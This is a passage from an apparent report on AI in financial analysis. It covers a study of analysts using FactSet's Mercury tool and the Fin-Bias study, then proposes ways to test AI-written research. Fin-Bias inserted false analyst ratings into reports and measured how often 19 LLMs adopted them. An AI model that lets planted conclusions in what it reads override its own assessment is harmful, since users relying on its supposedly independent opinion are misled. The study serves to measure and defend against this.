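The bank could turn this method into a backtest by comparing the scores for earnings, revenue, profitability and dividends with the company's accounts a year after each report. It would still need probabilities to measure calibration, because a score of +2 describes how favourable the analyst's view is, not how likely the event is.

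### Analysts who use AI

In December 2023 the data company FactSet launched Mercury, an AI tool that lets analysts query its databases in ordinary language and helps them make charts. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied 46,853 pairs of reports and companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They compared how reports that cited FactSet changed with how other reports changed, allowing for differences between analysts, brokers and companies.

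After the launch, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. Analysts were also more likely to publish them within three days of an earnings announcement. But the analysts' earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate than those of other analysts covering the same company. Comparing analysts of the same company cancels out most surprises that affect the whole market. Abnormal trading around the reports also fell by 21% of the sample average.

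Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Xue and colleagues also gave a machine-learning model the information in the reports, along with company data and recent forecasts, and the model's accuracy did not fall. They conclude that the tool gave busy analysts more material than they could check and combine.

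A citation of FactSet doesn't prove that an analyst used Mercury, and analysts who didn't cite FactSet may have used other AI tools. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the kinds of reports that cited it may have changed. The sample includes only analyst teams that published both before and after the launch, and only reports with a new earnings forecast.

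Despite these limits, the study describes a real case where a score based on the number of sources, topics and methods would have improved while the forecasts got worse.

### Fin-Bias

LLMs can also write the investment opinion themselves, but they may repeat the conclusion of any human research they read first. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, tested this with 8,868 analyst reports from Yahoo Finance. They asked 19 LLMs to rate each share as bullish, neutral or bearish after reading the report with the analyst's rating included, removed or replaced with a false one. The rating usually appeared only in the first sentence of a report of about 4,000 tokens.

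GPT-5's answer matched the analyst's rating on 94.6% of the reports when the rating was included and on 87.4% when it wasn't. That difference is modest, partly because the rest of the report usually supports the rating. The false ratings are a better test. Without a rating, GPT-5's answer differed from the analyst's on 12.6% of the reports, so it could have matched a false rating by coincidence at most that often. With a false rating included, it matched on 33.5%, so the false rating must have changed its answer on at least a fifth of the reports. Gemma 7B matched the false rating on only 11.5%, which is no more than the answers it would have given anyway could explain. On average, the 19 LLMs matched the false rating on about 38% of the reports.

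Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with share returns over the 60 trading days after each report. They adjusted for how strongly each share normally moves with the market, but not for other factors or trading costs. For each year, they labelled the top 30% of returns bullish, the bottom 30% bearish and the middle 40% neutral.

| Source of the ratings | Share that matched the later return |
|---|---|
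| Human analysts | 33.1% |
| GPT-5, with the analyst's rating | 33.0% |
| GPT-5, without the analyst's rating | 33.6% |
| GPT-5, with strongly opinionated sentences also removed | 34.2% |
| Best LLM with those sentences removed | 37.7% |
| Best LLM after extra training to resist the analyst's opinion | 38.2% |
| "Neutral" for every share | 40% |

Hu and Zhao emphasise that some LLMs did better than the analysts. But all of them did worse than answering "neutral" every time. The analysts rated 72% of the shares bullish and 27% neutral. Random ratings in those proportions would have been right 32.8% of the time, so the analysts' ratings contained almost no information about this outcome.

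The test is somewhat unfair to the analysts, because they usually look further ahead than 60 trading days. The LLMs may also have had an unfair advantage, because some of the reports dated from 2020 and named the companies, so a newer model's training data could have included what happened next. If so, it helped them very little. The LLMs tested were well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be harder to sway.

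A bank could run the same test by changing the analyst's conclusion in Northfield's file and leaving the accounts unchanged. If the AI system's probability of a breach rises from 20% to 50%, the system is mostly repeating the analyst. The bank should then be careful about counting the two as independent opinions when they agree.

### A live test of AI-written research

None of these studies is a live test that compares research written entirely by AI with later returns, and no such test appears to have been published by early December 2026. Xue and colleagues cite a 2026 study of AI-generated reports by amateur analysts, but it measured the market's reaction, which was weaker than usual.

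A live test based on portfolio returns would probably take far longer than an AI system stays in use. Lv's portfolio gained 1.04% a month, but its monthly returns had a standard deviation of 5.21%. By Miller's sample-size formula, an equally good AI system would need about 16 years of returns for an 80% chance of showing that its gain wasn't luck.

Scoring the claims in the reports would be much faster. If an AI system and human analysts forecast the quarterly earnings of the same 250 companies on the same day each quarter, there would be about 1,000 results to score in a year. The results would be correlated, but scoring them would involve no trading costs, and it would test the AI system's own forecasts as long as the system didn't see the human ratings.
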